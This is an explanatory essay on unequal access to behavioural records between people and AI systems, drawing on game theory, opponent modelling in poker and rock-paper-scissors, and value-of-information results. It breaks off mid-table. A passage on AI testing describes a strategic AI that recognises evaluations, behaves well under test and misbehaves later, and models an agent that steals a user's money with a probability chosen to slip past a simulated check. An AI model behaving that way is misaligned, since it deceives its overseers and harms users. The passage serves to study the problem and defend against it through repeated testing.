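# Unequal access to behavioural records when people compete with, bargain with or audit AI systems

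## Who holds whose record when a person faces an AI system?

Access to behavioural records is unequal when two parties compete, bargain or examine one another and only one of them can study how the other behaved before. Chess players, insurers and litigants faced this problem long before computers. Developers train AI systems on the recorded behaviour of millions of people, and the business that runs a system may also keep a file on each person who deals with it. That person, however, has usually seen very little of how the system behaves.

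A customer finds an unexplained $60 charge on her phone bill and disputes it in the company's chat window. The reply comes from an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can look things up and take actions as well as write. Salesforce, which sells such agents, lists explaining charges and processing refunds among their common uses. According to *AI and Customer Service*, a guide from another vendor, Webex, AI draws on a customer's full history of purchases, earlier contacts and stated preferences. The company may therefore be able to see her every late payment and past complaint, including how quickly she gave up last time. She has never seen how the agent treated anyone else, so she does not know whether it grants most refunds on a second request or cannot grant them at all.

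Vendors describe their products at their best, and actual use can fall short. An article that Reuters (2026) carried, apparently as sponsored content, describes chats in which the agent treats every visitor as new, even a shopper who has just spent 15 minutes failing to process a return. In these chats, the company has a history of the shopper that the agent lacks. What "the AI" knows about a person often depends on whether the term refers to the model, the firm that made it or the firm that uses it.

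### Records, transcripts and opponent models

A record is stored evidence of what a person or system did earlier, such as moves, prompts, purchases or outputs. For an AI agent, the most detailed kind is the transcript, a step-by-step log of one run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the complete record of a trial, including outputs, reasoning, intermediate results and tool calls (the requests an agent sends to other software). OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines a "trace" similarly.

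An AI agent's transcript is different from the outcome of its task. In a sample refund task from Anthropic, the agent has to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than 100 and send a confirmation. Each step leaves a tool call in the transcript, but the company's accounts show whether the money moved. A customer who saves her chat window has only the messages from the transcript and no proof of the outcome.

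Records also differ in whom they describe. A population record describes how people in general behave, and an individual record describes the particular person or system one faces. The phone company may have both a record of how each past billing dispute unfolded and this customer's own file.

A party can use either kind of record to build an opponent model, which predicts what the other side will do. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) define such a model as a function that takes some part of the observed history and returns a prediction, such as the other side's next action, its goal, or a general style like "aggressive". The classical example in their survey is fictitious play, from 1951, in which each player predicts the other's next move from the frequencies of past moves. If an opponent has played rock in 60 of 100 rounds, the model gives rock a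 probability of 60%. More elaborate models estimate what the other side wants. The survey covers 2008 work by Hindriks and Tykhonov in which negotiating software used each new bid to update its estimate of how much weight the other party gives to each issue. The word "opponent" comes from chess research and need not imply hostility. For example, a tutoring program can model a player to point out that player's weaknesses.

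### What each party can see

At least five parties may hold records in an encounter with an AI system: the model itself, the developer that trained it, the business that puts it to use (the deployer), the user who deals with it, and an auditor who examines it on someone's behalf.

The division between the first three is partly technical. According to an Anthropic help page, when a business builds a product on Claude, its software sends the model the earlier messages, instructions and tools with each new exchange so that the model has the full context. In a billing dispute run this way, the deployer keeps the individual record from one exchange to the next, and the model works with whatever the deployer supplies.

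Even a business that deploys an Anthropic model can read at most a summary of the model's reasoning, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. The business receives the full reasoning only as an encrypted copy, which it sends back unchanged in later turns.

What the developer keeps depends on the contract. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or other needs require it. It does not train on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement under which the company keeps no prompts or responses from eligible customers once it has processed a request. If the phone customer complains six weeks after her chat, the deployer may well have the only surviving copy.

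The table below shows who typically holds whose record in four settings. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail so that its makers can fix the failures. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which a court can order each side to hand over relevant evidence.

| Party | Match | Negotiation or dispute | Audit or red-team exercise | Legal challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Patterns from training; the current game | Patterns from training; whatever the deployer supplies | The test in front of it, often with no memory of earlier tests | No part in the case |
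| Developer | Training data, the system's test games, the opponent's published games | Training data; perhaps recent logs | Model weights, training data, internal test results | The same, plus any logs it kept |
| Deployer | Usually the same firm as the developer | The person's file and the transcripts of other people's sessions | Its own instructions, settings and logs | The claimant's file and transcripts |
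| User | Own games; any games the developer released | Own messages and receipts | Usually no part | Own copies, plus what discovery yields |
| Auditor | Usually no part | Usually no part | Outputs, and more where access allows | What the court lets an expert see |

Users have little access to records of any kind. In a match, the gap in access depends largely on what the developer chooses to release, which was an issue in Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. What an auditor can examine depends on the type of access. Black-box access permits only queries, white-box access includes the model's weights and internal activations, and outside-the-box access covers data, documents and internal findings. Parity of access would mean that each side can study comparable records of the other, but it would not make the two sides equally strong.

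### Types, and the chance draw that produces them

In game theory, a game is any situation in which the results of people's choices depend on what others choose. In a game of incomplete information, some player does not know a fact about another player or about the payoffs, and the side that knows it is called the informed player. The phone company knows how it has configured its agent, and the customer knows how far she will take her complaint, so each is the informed player on one matter. A record of the other side's behaviour reduces what each has to guess.

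Such games were long difficult to analyse. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) traced the difficulty to an apparently infinite regress. The customer's best move depends on what she expects of the company, what she thinks the company expects of her, what she thinks it thinks she expects, and so on.

Harsanyi modelled players' ignorance of each other by adding an imaginary lottery before the first move. Chance draws a type for each player from a probability distribution that both players know. A player's type is whatever is private to them: their payoffs, resources and beliefs. Each player sees their own type but knows only the probabilities of the other's. They are then uncertain about the result of a draw, like a poker player who can't see an opponent's hand, and the standard methods of game theory can handle that uncertainty. Equivalently,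 chance draws the players themselves from "hypothetical populations" that mix individuals of different types.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent in the billing dispute is either lenient and refunds 80% of disputes like this one, or strict and refunds 20%. The strict type is plausible, since Entrepreneur describes companies that measure success by deflecting customers rather than by solving their problems. The customer does not know which type she faces and considers them equally likely. She then reads three transcripts of similar disputes, all of which ended in refusal. A lenient agent would refuse all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.008, and a strict one with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. The odds that the agent is strict therefore move from 1:1 to 64:1. Three transcripts are enough to make her about 98% sure that it is strict, provided that the cases resemble hers and the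 company has not changed the settings since.

Harsanyi's notion of a type also covers what a player knows about the other side. In his example, two firms compete on price, and neither is sure of the other's costs. He models this with four chance events. Two fix each firm's costs and finances, and the other two fix how much each firm learns about its rival. A player may therefore be uncertain whether the opponent holds a record of that player's behaviour. The phone customer does not know whether the agent has her file open, and her best approach may depend on whether it does.

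The assumption that both players know the odds in the lottery fits this case least well. The phone company can estimate from its logs what share of customers give up after one refusal, but the customer was guessing when they put even odds on a strict agent. Harsanyi was aware of this problem. The third part of his paper covers games in which the players' probabilities do not come from one shared distribution, and the second part includes a numerical example of exploiting an opponent's erroneous beliefs. A population record is therefore useful even to a company that knows nothing about the individual customer, because it gives the company a sound basis for odds that the customer can only guess.

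### Whether one side's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, such as a chess match, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. If a record of the opponent's games raises a player's expected score, it lowers the opponent's by the same amount.

Most dealings with a business are not zero-sum. When a customer disputes a $60 charge, the $60 is a straight transfer, but both sides lose if the dispute drags on, and both may gain if the customer stays. An agent with access to her file can refund her within a minute if it shows that the company billed her twice, but the same access can cost her the $60 if it shows that she drops every complaint after one refusal. The effect of the imbalance depends on how the deployer uses the record, and the record's size does not determine that. Audits also combine shared and conflicting interests, since a developer and an auditor may both want a safe product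 while the developer also wants a clean report.

### General training data and a file on one person

A model trained on text from millions of people has something like a record of the population. It may predict fairly well how people in general respond to a refusal, an apology or a partial offer. But it may have no record of the phone customer, whose file is in the company's database and reaches the model only if the company supplies it.

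The two kinds of record are most useful together. Albrecht and Stone describe a family of methods, type-based reasoning, that combines them. The modeller first derives a set of types, for instance from historical data, and then uses the particular opponent's actions to work out which type fits. Suppose the phone company estimates from its logs that 70% of customers are quitters, who drop a dispute after one refusal nine times in ten, and 30% are persisters, who drop it one time in ten. From the population record alone, the chance that a given customer gives up is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. Now suppose the company also has the customer's individual record, which shows that she persisted in both of her earlier disputes. A quitter would do that with probability 0.01 and a persister with probability 0.81. Weighting these probabilities by the 70% and 30% shares gives odds of about 35 to 1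 that she is a persister, and the chance that she gives up this time falls from 66% to about 12%.

The speed of that reversal depends on the population record, which supplied the customer types. Without it, the company would have two observations and no way to judge how much weight to give them. Albrecht and Stone note that a few observations can often identify an opponent's type if the true type, or one close to it, is among those under consideration. A customer who persists for a reason the company has never seen will not fit any of its types.

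### When the tester has the better record

The imbalance can also favour people over the AI system. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that one can run several copies of an AI, erase its memory or inspect its source code. None of this can be done to a human customer. A tester can put the same system through the same situation a thousand times and keep every transcript, while a system without memory has no record of the earlier tests.

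Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, put this in Harsanyi's terms. The AI is one of two types, aligned (it aims to do what its evaluators want) or misaligned, and the evaluator initially considers them equally likely. If a misaligned system misbehaved at random in 1% of tasks, 1,000 clean tests would bring the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues call this reasoning naive because it treats the system's behaviour as fixed. A system that reasons strategically and can tell when it is being tested might behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

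*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives an example that shows how much an AI agent could gain by telling a simulation from reality. The agent is to manage a user's money, and its payoff is 1 for investing the money and 3 for stealing it. The user first runs the agent once in a simulation, and if it steals there, it never gets the money and ends with 0. Because the agent cannot distinguish the simulation from reality, it must steal with the same probability p in both. Its expected payoff is (1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p) = 1 + p − 2p², which reaches its maximum of 9/8 when the agent steals a quarter of the time. An agent that could recognise the simulation would invest there, steal afterwards and get 3.

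That single test cuts the user's risk of theft from certainty to 3/16, since the agent must pass the test (probability 3/4) and then steal (1/4). With a second test on the same terms, the agent does best by never stealing, because its payoff becomes (1 − p)²(1 + 2p), which is highest when p, its probability of stealing, is zero. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), repeated simulation screens out agents that misbehave with some fixed probability, because their chance of escaping notice shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and it also gives a misaligned agent a reason to behave well most or all of the time.

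These advantages go to whoever can run many tests in private, usually the developer or an auditor it cooperates with. The phone customer could open several chats and try a different argument in each, but the chats would run on the company's system, and every attempt could go into her file.

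## When is an opponent's past worth knowing?

After reading three transcripts, the phone customer went from even odds to near certainty that she faced a strict agent. The value of that knowledge depends on what she would have done without it. Suppose a dispute takes an hour of her time, which she values at $20. The lenient agent refunds 80% of disputes like hers, so she recovers an average of $48 of the $60 and gains $28 after subtracting the value of her time. The strict agent refunds 20%, an average of $12, so she loses $8. At even odds she gains $10 on average, so without more information she should dispute the charge. If she could learn the agent's type first, she would dispute only with the lenient one and gain $14 on average, so learning the type is worth $4 to her.

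Decision theorists use one formula for all such cases. Ponssard (1974), in *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations*, sets it out before turning to competition. In slightly simpler notation it reads:

value of information = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ E[u(a) | s] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

Here s is a signal, such as a set of transcripts, a is an action and u(a) is its payoff. The sum is the expected payoff of the best choice after each signal, weighted by the signal's probability. Subtracting the expected payoff of the best choice without any signal gives the most that a decision-maker should pay for the information. This value is never negative for someone acting alone, because she can ignore what she learns, but it can easily be zero. If the customer valued her hour at $10, a dispute would be worth her time against either agent, so the transcripts would not change what she did.

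The formula assumes that the thing she is learning about does not react. Ponssard points out, however, that competitors may change their behaviour once they know that someone is gathering information, and that they can also learn from what the informed side then does. Under those conditions, extra information can even hurt its holder.

### A small bias in rock-paper-scissors

In one version of rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the opponent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. A player who knows this and always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average of 0.1 points a round. Without a record of the opponent's moves, the player has no reason to prefer any move and expects 0, so the record is worth 0.1 points a round.

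In rock-paper-scissors, a record of an opponent's past moves doesn't help if the opponent picks each move at random a third of the time, because every reply then wins as often as it loses. This is the game's Nash equilibrium strategy: when both players use it, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In any two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can expect at least the value of the game, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors that value is 0.

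A 10-point gap between rock and scissors is hard to see in a short record. Playing paper for one round scores +1 with probability 0.4, −1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 0.7 − 0.1², or 0.69, and the standard deviation is about 0.83. Over n rounds, the standard error of the observed gap is 0.83/√n. A gap of 0.1 is two standard errors wide when the standard error is 0.05, which takes 0.69/0.0025, or about 275 rounds. Even then, the observed gap will by chance be smaller than the true one about half the time. A 5-point gap would take about 1,100 rounds. Matches against people are rarely that long. In a 2005 study of poker, Hoehn, Southey and colleagues put them at a few hundred hands at most.

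A player can act on less evidence when the opponent cannot react, because the main reason to wait is the risk that the opponent will retaliate. Responding to the opponent's most frequent move so far has a positive expected return from early on, and a wrong guess against this opponent loses at most 0.1 a round.

What the record contains also matters. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation. The opponent plays each move equally often, so a tally of past moves doesn't help predict the next one, but a player who knows the order can win every round.

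Rock-paper-scissors programs leave patterns that opponents can exploit. In *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, a hobbyist recalls writing programs that won 60–65% of their matches against other programs, while the top ones won closer to 80%. A program that chose among the three moves at random with equal probability would have won about as many matches as it lost.

### What a record needs in order to pay

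An opponent's record has value only if the opponent departs from equilibrium play and keeps doing so, the sample is large enough to reveal the habit, and the player has a reply to it.

Sample size is often the problem in poker, because play divides into many different situations. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, built a program that acts on an opponent's habit only when the statistical evidence is firm. They tested it mainly in Leduc hold'em, a two-player poker game with six cards, small enough for a computer to solve. If the opponent takes some action 28% of the time where equilibrium play calls for 10%, the program needs on the order of 1,000 observations to confirm the difference. That is more than the 275 rounds above, even though the gap is wider, because the program applies a stricter test: it monitors 30 frequencies at once, can check them after any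 hand and ignores deviations below a set margin. A match of 800 hands supplies only tens of observations of each type of situation. Of 12 opponents with slight biases spread across their play, the program found enough evidence to act against one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

A program can also fail to confirm large mistakes. In a bigger version of the game, Li and Huang set up three opponents who blundered badly in one situation. A perfect reply would have earned at least 1.3 chips a hand, but the program earned nothing in 800 hands because the situation came up too rarely.

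An old record can also hide a recent change in behaviour. One opponent of Li and Huang's program played the equilibrium strategy for 400 hands and then switched to a strongly biased one. The program was slow to detect the change because its counts still included the 400 earlier hands, and it kept playing the equilibrium strategy.

Sometimes a player knows an opponent's habit but cannot exploit it. A goalkeeper may know from years of film that a striker shoots for the top corner and still be unable to reach the ball. Programs have a similar difficulty in large games, where they usually look only a few moves ahead and assume perfect play after that. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) imagine an opponent who hears "please let me win" and gives up some moves later. A program that stops searching before that point cannot use the weakness even if it knows about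 it. Their method also applies the model of the opponent beyond the search limit, and it more than doubled the program's earnings against opponents who made their mistakes beyond that limit.

### The risk in answering paper

A player who answers paper in every round earns 0.1 a round from the biased opponent but loses 1 a round to an opponent who notices and switches to scissors. One punished round cancels ten rounds of gains. The player gains on average only if the chance of punishment in each round is below 1 in 11.

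Game theorists measure this danger as exploitability, which Milec and colleagues define as the expected amount a fully rational opponent can win above the value of the game. Equal thirds has an exploitability of 0, and the biased opponent's own strategy has one of 0.1.

| Player's strategy | Earnings per round against 40% rock, 30% paper, 30% scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0 | 0 |
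| Always paper | 0.1 | 1 |
| Half paper, a quarter each of rock and scissors | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Two-thirds paper, one-third rock | 0.067 | 0.33 |

The last row offers a much better trade-off than the others, with two-thirds of the available gain for one-third of the risk. Rock gains nothing against the biased opponent, but it beats an opponent who plays scissors to beat paper.

Researchers find such hedges by computing a restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model built from the record with probability p, and is otherwise a rational opponent who knows what the player is attempting. The player then looks for the best strategy against that combination. In the example, p = 0.9 gives the mixture of two-thirds paper and one-third rock. If p is below 5/6, the best choice is to stay at equal thirds, so a player who is only 80% sure of the model should not act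 on it.

The tradeoff between gain and risk can be better in poker. Against one strongly biased opponent in Leduc hold'em, Li and Huang found that a restricted response with p = 0.5 captured 46% of the maximum gain at 6% of the exploitability. The tradeoff is worse in matching pennies, where each point a player could gain by trusting a prediction adds a point to the possible loss if it is wrong. In this game, two players each show one side of a coin, and one of them wins a point if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. According to *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024), a player who falls at most 1 − λ points short of the best reply when a prediction is right must risk falling at least 1 + λ short when it is wrong. Ignoring the prediction (λ = 0) makes both shortfalls 1, and trusting it completely (λ = 1) makes them 0 and 2.

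### Risking only what the opponent has given away

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game in expectation. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023). The player does this by never risking more than the opponent's errors have already yielded.

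The player keeps a running balance, k, which starts at zero, and begins with equilibrium play. If the opponent makes a move that loses something even against that play, the loss is a "gift" and the player adds it to the balance. In general, the update after each round is

new k = k + u − v

where v is the value of the game and u is the player's expected payoff that round, given the opponent's move. Because u averages over the player's own random choices, a lucky win does not count as a gift. In one of the algorithms, the player switches to the best reply to the opponent model only when that reply's exploitability is no more than k. If the opponent punishes it, the balance falls, and the player goes back to equilibrium play once k no longer covers the risk.

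This method never lets a player exploit an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time. Every move ties on average against equal thirds, so the opponent gives no gifts, the balance stays at zero and the player can never favour paper. If the game had a fourth move that lost to the other three, an opponent who played it once against equal thirds would give away a full point, enough to cover the most the player could lose by playing paper in one round. To keep its guarantee, the method therefore leaves alone any habit that loses the opponent nothing against equilibrium play.

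The method also requires an exact equilibrium strategy. Nobody can compute one for the largest games, such as two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Jeary and Turrini adapted the method for players who have only an approximate equilibrium strategy. These players measure safety against the worst result that their own starting strategy could produce, a lower standard that they can meet.

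Li and Huang set a fixed limit on losses instead. Before their program adopts a new strategy, it computes exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the strategy if that amount is above 0.15 chips a hand. The guarantee is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's, because the program can lose up to 0.15 chips a hand on average even if it has received no gifts, but it holds even if the opponent model is completely wrong.

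In one of Li and Huang's tests, the opponent set a trap by playing with a strong bias until the program began to exploit it, then switching to the best reply. The program lost 0.009 chips a hand with the budget in force and 1.25 without it. Caution also reduces winnings. Over 24 artificial opponents with fixed habits, the budgeted program's average gain had reached 0.209 chips a hand by the end of the match, compared with 1.169 for a player who knew each opponent's strategy from the start.

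### When the cards stay hidden

Rock-paper-scissors players see every move, so they can model an opponent by counting how often each move is played. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, notes that the observed frequencies approach the true ones with more rounds if the opponent's strategy is fixed. In games such as chess, a player could in principle do the same for each position.

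Counting an opponent's past moves fails in poker because players who fold do not show their cards. Kuhn poker, the simplest version, has a deck of one king, one queen and one jack, and each player gets one card. Suppose the first player bets with the king and the second player folds, holding either the queen or the jack. Folding the jack is right, since it cannot win, but folding the queen is a matter of judgement. The first player cannot tell which card was folded and so does not know which count to increase. The hands that are shown are not a fair sample either, because they are the ones in which nobody folded.

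A common way round this is to draw a handful of possible strategies before the match. After each hand, the modeller gives more weight to the strategies that fit the evidence, then plays the best reply to the weighted average. This method, Bayesian Best Response, resembles the type-based reasoning that Albrecht and Stone describe. Ganzfried proves that it can settle on a wrong model however long the record is. In Ganzfried's rock-paper-scissors example, if the opponent plays rock 80% of the time and none of the candidate strategies plays it more than 50%, no average of the candidates can exceed 50% either.

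The method can fail even if the average of the candidates is exactly right. In Ganzfried's second example, the opponent plays each move a third of the time. The candidates play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which average to a third for each move. But each candidate's weight depends on how probable it makes the whole record. If the record contains equal numbers of each move, the candidate whose three probabilities have the largest product makes it most probable. The products are 0.032, 0.018 and 0.030, so the first candidate's small advantage compounds as the record grows, until it has practically all the weight. The modeller then plays scissors every time and expects to earn 0.2 points a round. It actually averages zero, and could lose a full point a round to an opponent who notices and plays rock.

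Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible strategies, rather than a few candidates, for the one that is most probable given the prior assumptions and the record. Where a card stayed hidden, it adds up the probabilities of all the cards the opponent could have held. Any local maximum is also the global one, so a computer can find the best answer reliably. Ganzfried tested the method in Kuhn poker against 100 randomly generated opponents, for 3,000 hands each. By the end it was earning 0.573 a hand, while a player who knew the opponent's strategy could earn at most 0.576. Bayesian Best Response reached 0.557. The best equilibrium strategy, chosen with hindsight for each opponent, earned 0.173. A good model of the opponent therefore added about 0.4 a hand, although randomly generated opponents are weak and these never changed their strategies.

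The proof that the new method converges on the truth also requires the player to keep making moves that reveal how the opponent plays. Playing the best reply to the current model does not guarantee this. A player who always bets with the king, for instance, never learns how the opponent would have responded if the player had checked with it. A record's value may therefore depend partly on earlier moves that were not the most profitable at the time.

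### Two systems that learn from an opponent's history

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) describes a neural network that learns to model and exploit opponents in Leduc hold'em. The network is a transformer, the type used in language models. At each decision it receives 25 numbers. Nine describe the cards, the pot and the state of play, and one marks whose turn it is. The other 15 summarise the opponent's record as the rates at which it has folded, called and raised in each of five contexts, such as when facing a raise.

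Training had two phases. In the first, the network learned to predict the opponent's next action while the system played the equilibrium strategy, with random moves 15% of the time to see how opponents respond to unusual play. In the second, the network learned to play the best reply to each opponent, with a pull back towards equilibrium. The pull was zero for opponents with an exploitability of 0.40 or more and grew steadily as exploitability fell below that. StratFormer had a population record of 50 artificial opponents to train on, and it built up an individual record of its current opponent during a match.

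Caen and colleagues then tested StratFormer against 12 new opponents, in three trials of 3,000 hands each, and compared its results with those of the equilibrium strategy on the same deals. On average, StratFormer earned 0.106 big blinds (poker's standard unit of betting) a hand more than the equilibrium strategy, and it did better against eight of the 12 opponents. Most of the average gain came from a single "maniac", who raised constantly and had an exploitability of 1.26. StratFormer gained 0.821 against that opponent. Without the maniac, the average gain falls to about 0.04, which is less than the 0.05 StratFormer gave up against equilibrium play.

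The system did worst against an opponent who called slightly too often, losing 0.171 a hand relative to equilibrium play. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds. They conclude that the system must learn how to respond to an opponent as well as how to model one accurately.

These figures do not isolate the value of the individual record, since StratFormer's training on weak opponents also changed how it played. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) came closer in *AlphaExploitem*. They trained a program to read the full sequence of earlier hands against an opponent, then ran the same program with that history hidden. Access to the history roughly doubled its winnings per hand. In Leduc hold'em, it won about 1.0 big blinds a hand against a set of weak opponents, compared with about 0.5 for an older design that sees only the current hand and had not trained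 against weak players. It did about as well against weak opponents it had not faced in training.

The weak opponents in both studies were programs with fixed habits. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* treats deceptive opponents and inaccurate models as separate dangers, and notes that most earlier methods protect against only one. Caen and colleagues leave human players, and opponents who change strategy during a match, to future work.

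## Can more information hurt its holder, and does using it give it away?

StratFormer and AlphaExploitem beat programs whose habits stayed the same whether or not anyone studied them. People and companies, as Ponssard warned, react both to being observed and to what the informed side then does. Their reaction to being observed can leave the holder of a record worse off than if it had none, and they can work out what the record contains from how the holder acts.

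### Acting alone and in zero-sum games

David Blackwell showed in 1953 that, for a person who acts alone, one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first (restated in Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021, *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*). A garbling is a source that could be reproduced by adding random noise to the original. Suppose a friend reads the phone customer's transcripts to her and gets one outcome in ten wrong at random. The friend's version cannot help her more than the transcripts themselves, whatever she has to decide.

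Many pairs of sources are not related in this way, and for these the amount of information is a poor guide to value. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) uses an example with a safe action that yields 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 2. Suppose the risky action is approving an AI system, which gains 1 if the system is sound and loses 2 if it is faulty. One test never passes a faulty system but fails half of the sound ones, so acting on it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A second test passes every sound system and 30% of the faulty ones, so it is worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.20. The second test provides more information about the system by the standard measure, mutual information (0.49 bits against 0.31), but is worth less because approving a faulty system loses more than rejecting a sound one.

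Blackwell's guarantee carries over to zero-sum games. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2021) states that a player is better off when her own information improves or her opponent's gets worse, as long as both start from the same probabilities (a common prior). Like someone acting alone, she can ignore what she learns and still secure whatever she could secure before, even if her opponent knows she has the new information. In a zero-sum game, the amount she can secure is also what she gets when both sides play well.

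### Two firms and one observation

In other games, a player may be unable to ignore information even when she would like to. In the standard example, a duopoly, two firms make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price of 12 minus their total output. If a firm cannot see its rival's output but expects it to be q, its best choice is (12 − q)/2. Both firms' expectations are correct only when each makes 4 units. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

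Now suppose that one firm, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing its own, and that the other firm, the leader, knows this. If the leader makes q units, the follower will make (12 − q)/2, so the leader earns q(12 − q)/2, which is highest when q is 6. The follower then makes 3 units and the price is 3. The leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9, which is 7 less than the follower earned when it could not see the leader's output.

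The follower would like to threaten to make 4 units however many it sees the leader make, because the leader would then do best by making 4 as well. But Bertschinger and colleagues point out that this threat is not credible. Once the leader has made 6 units, the follower would earn 9 by making 3 and only 8 by making 4.

The follower loses because the leader knows the follower can see its output. Suppose instead that the leader knows only that there is an even chance of this. The leader then makes 4.8 units and the follower makes 3.6, for a profit of 12.96. The follower earns this amount whether or not it sees the leader's output, because if it can't see the output, it guesses correctly. Its profit is therefore about 3 lower because of the leader's suspicion, not because it looked. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected on similar grounds to comparing a game in which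 a player has information with a separate game in which she lacks it. Neyman placed both situations inside one larger game and proved that a player cannot be worse off at equilibrium when only her information improves. A business that quietly keeps a file on a customer therefore runs little risk of the follower's loss until customers know about the file and plan around it.

The leader's advantage may also depend on how clearly the follower can see the leader's move. Bertschinger and colleagues discuss a version in which each firm has two possible moves and the follower's payoff falls from 4 to 2 if it sees perfectly. Kyle Bagwell had shown that the slightest noise in the follower's view removes this effect from any equilibrium in which neither firm randomises. In such an equilibrium, the follower is already sure what the leader will do and attributes any unexpected observation to noise, so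 the leader cannot influence it. When Bertschinger and colleagues also considered equilibria with randomised moves and imperfectly rational firms, they found that a clearer view could help both firms, help either one alone, or hurt both, depending on the initial amount of noise.

### Who gains when a player learns more

*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples of games in which extra information benefits everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. Zero-sum games in which the players have common beliefs are the only class where extra information can't hurt the player who receives it. Even a small departure from either condition can lead a player to refuse information.

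One of their examples, which Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel retell, shows how information can hurt both sides. Two players guess the colour of a card, which is equally likely to be red or black, and the second player hears the first one's guess. If both make the same guess, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player always contradicts the first, and each expects $3. When both have seen it, they both name the true colour and each get $2. Seeing the card lowers their joint winnings from $6 to $4 because it removes their reason to disagree.

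More information is safe for everyone if the players' interests coincide closely enough. *Positive value of information in games* shows that this holds when, with the fuller information, one combination of payoffs is best for every player. Some equilibrium then produces that combination, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. An agent and a customer who both want only to correct a double billing are in roughly this position.

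Bertschinger and colleagues prove more generally that, in almost any game, some small change to what a player observes both reduces the amount of information and raises that player's expected payoff. The exceptions are cases where information and payoff increase fastest in exactly the same direction. The result also covers zero-sum games and people acting alone. It is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which concerns only changes that add noise, because a change here may trade one kind of error for another, as in the choice between the two tests above. Bertschinger and colleagues also give a condition, never met in zero-sum games, under which all players would gain from less information.

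People seem to understand that having less information can benefit them. Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, paired up laboratory subjects and presented each pair with two games. Each subject could learn for free which of the two they were playing, and their partner was told whether they had chosen to find out before the game began. Subjects recognised that turning the information down could lead their partner to cooperate more, and their refusals fitted the pattern theory predicts for rational players. Jamison and Karlan, in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, found a similar effect in an experimental auction, where bidders who did not know each other's valuations earned more than bidders who did. In theory, bidders who know that they value the prize equally will bid away their entire profit.

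These results apply to records that both sides know about. For example, a shopper who knows that a store sets prices from purchase histories may delay buying, and having the history could then hurt the store.

### The Aumann–Maschler model

In a zero-sum game, knowing more cannot hurt a player, but using the knowledge may reveal it to the opponent. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed this problem in the 1960s, partly in a report on gradual disarmament for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In their model, chance selects one of several games, and only player 1 learns which one. The two players then play it repeatedly. Both know the odds of the initial draw and see every move, but player 2 does not see the payoffs. Player 1 tries to maximise the long-run average payoff, while player 2 tries to minimise it.

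*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) introduces the model through three examples, each with two equally likely games, a and b. In the first, player 1 has a row in each game that always yields 0, while the other row risks a loss of 1. Player 1 can play the safe row, which reveals to player 2 which game it is, but player 2 cannot use this knowledge.

In the second example, player 1 gets 1 if the players choose Top and Left in game a, or Bottom and Right in game b, and otherwise gets 0. If they play only once, player 1 should choose Top in a and Bottom in b, for an expected payoff of 1/2. Over many rounds this strategy does very badly, because player 2 learns the game from the first move and holds player 1 to 0 in every later round. Player 1 does best in the long run by ignoring the information and choosing Top or Bottom by coin toss, which earns an average of 1/4 a round.

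The third example has the following payoffs to player 1, who chooses the row.

| | Game a: Left | Game a: Middle | Game a: Right | Game b: Left | Game b: Middle | Game b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
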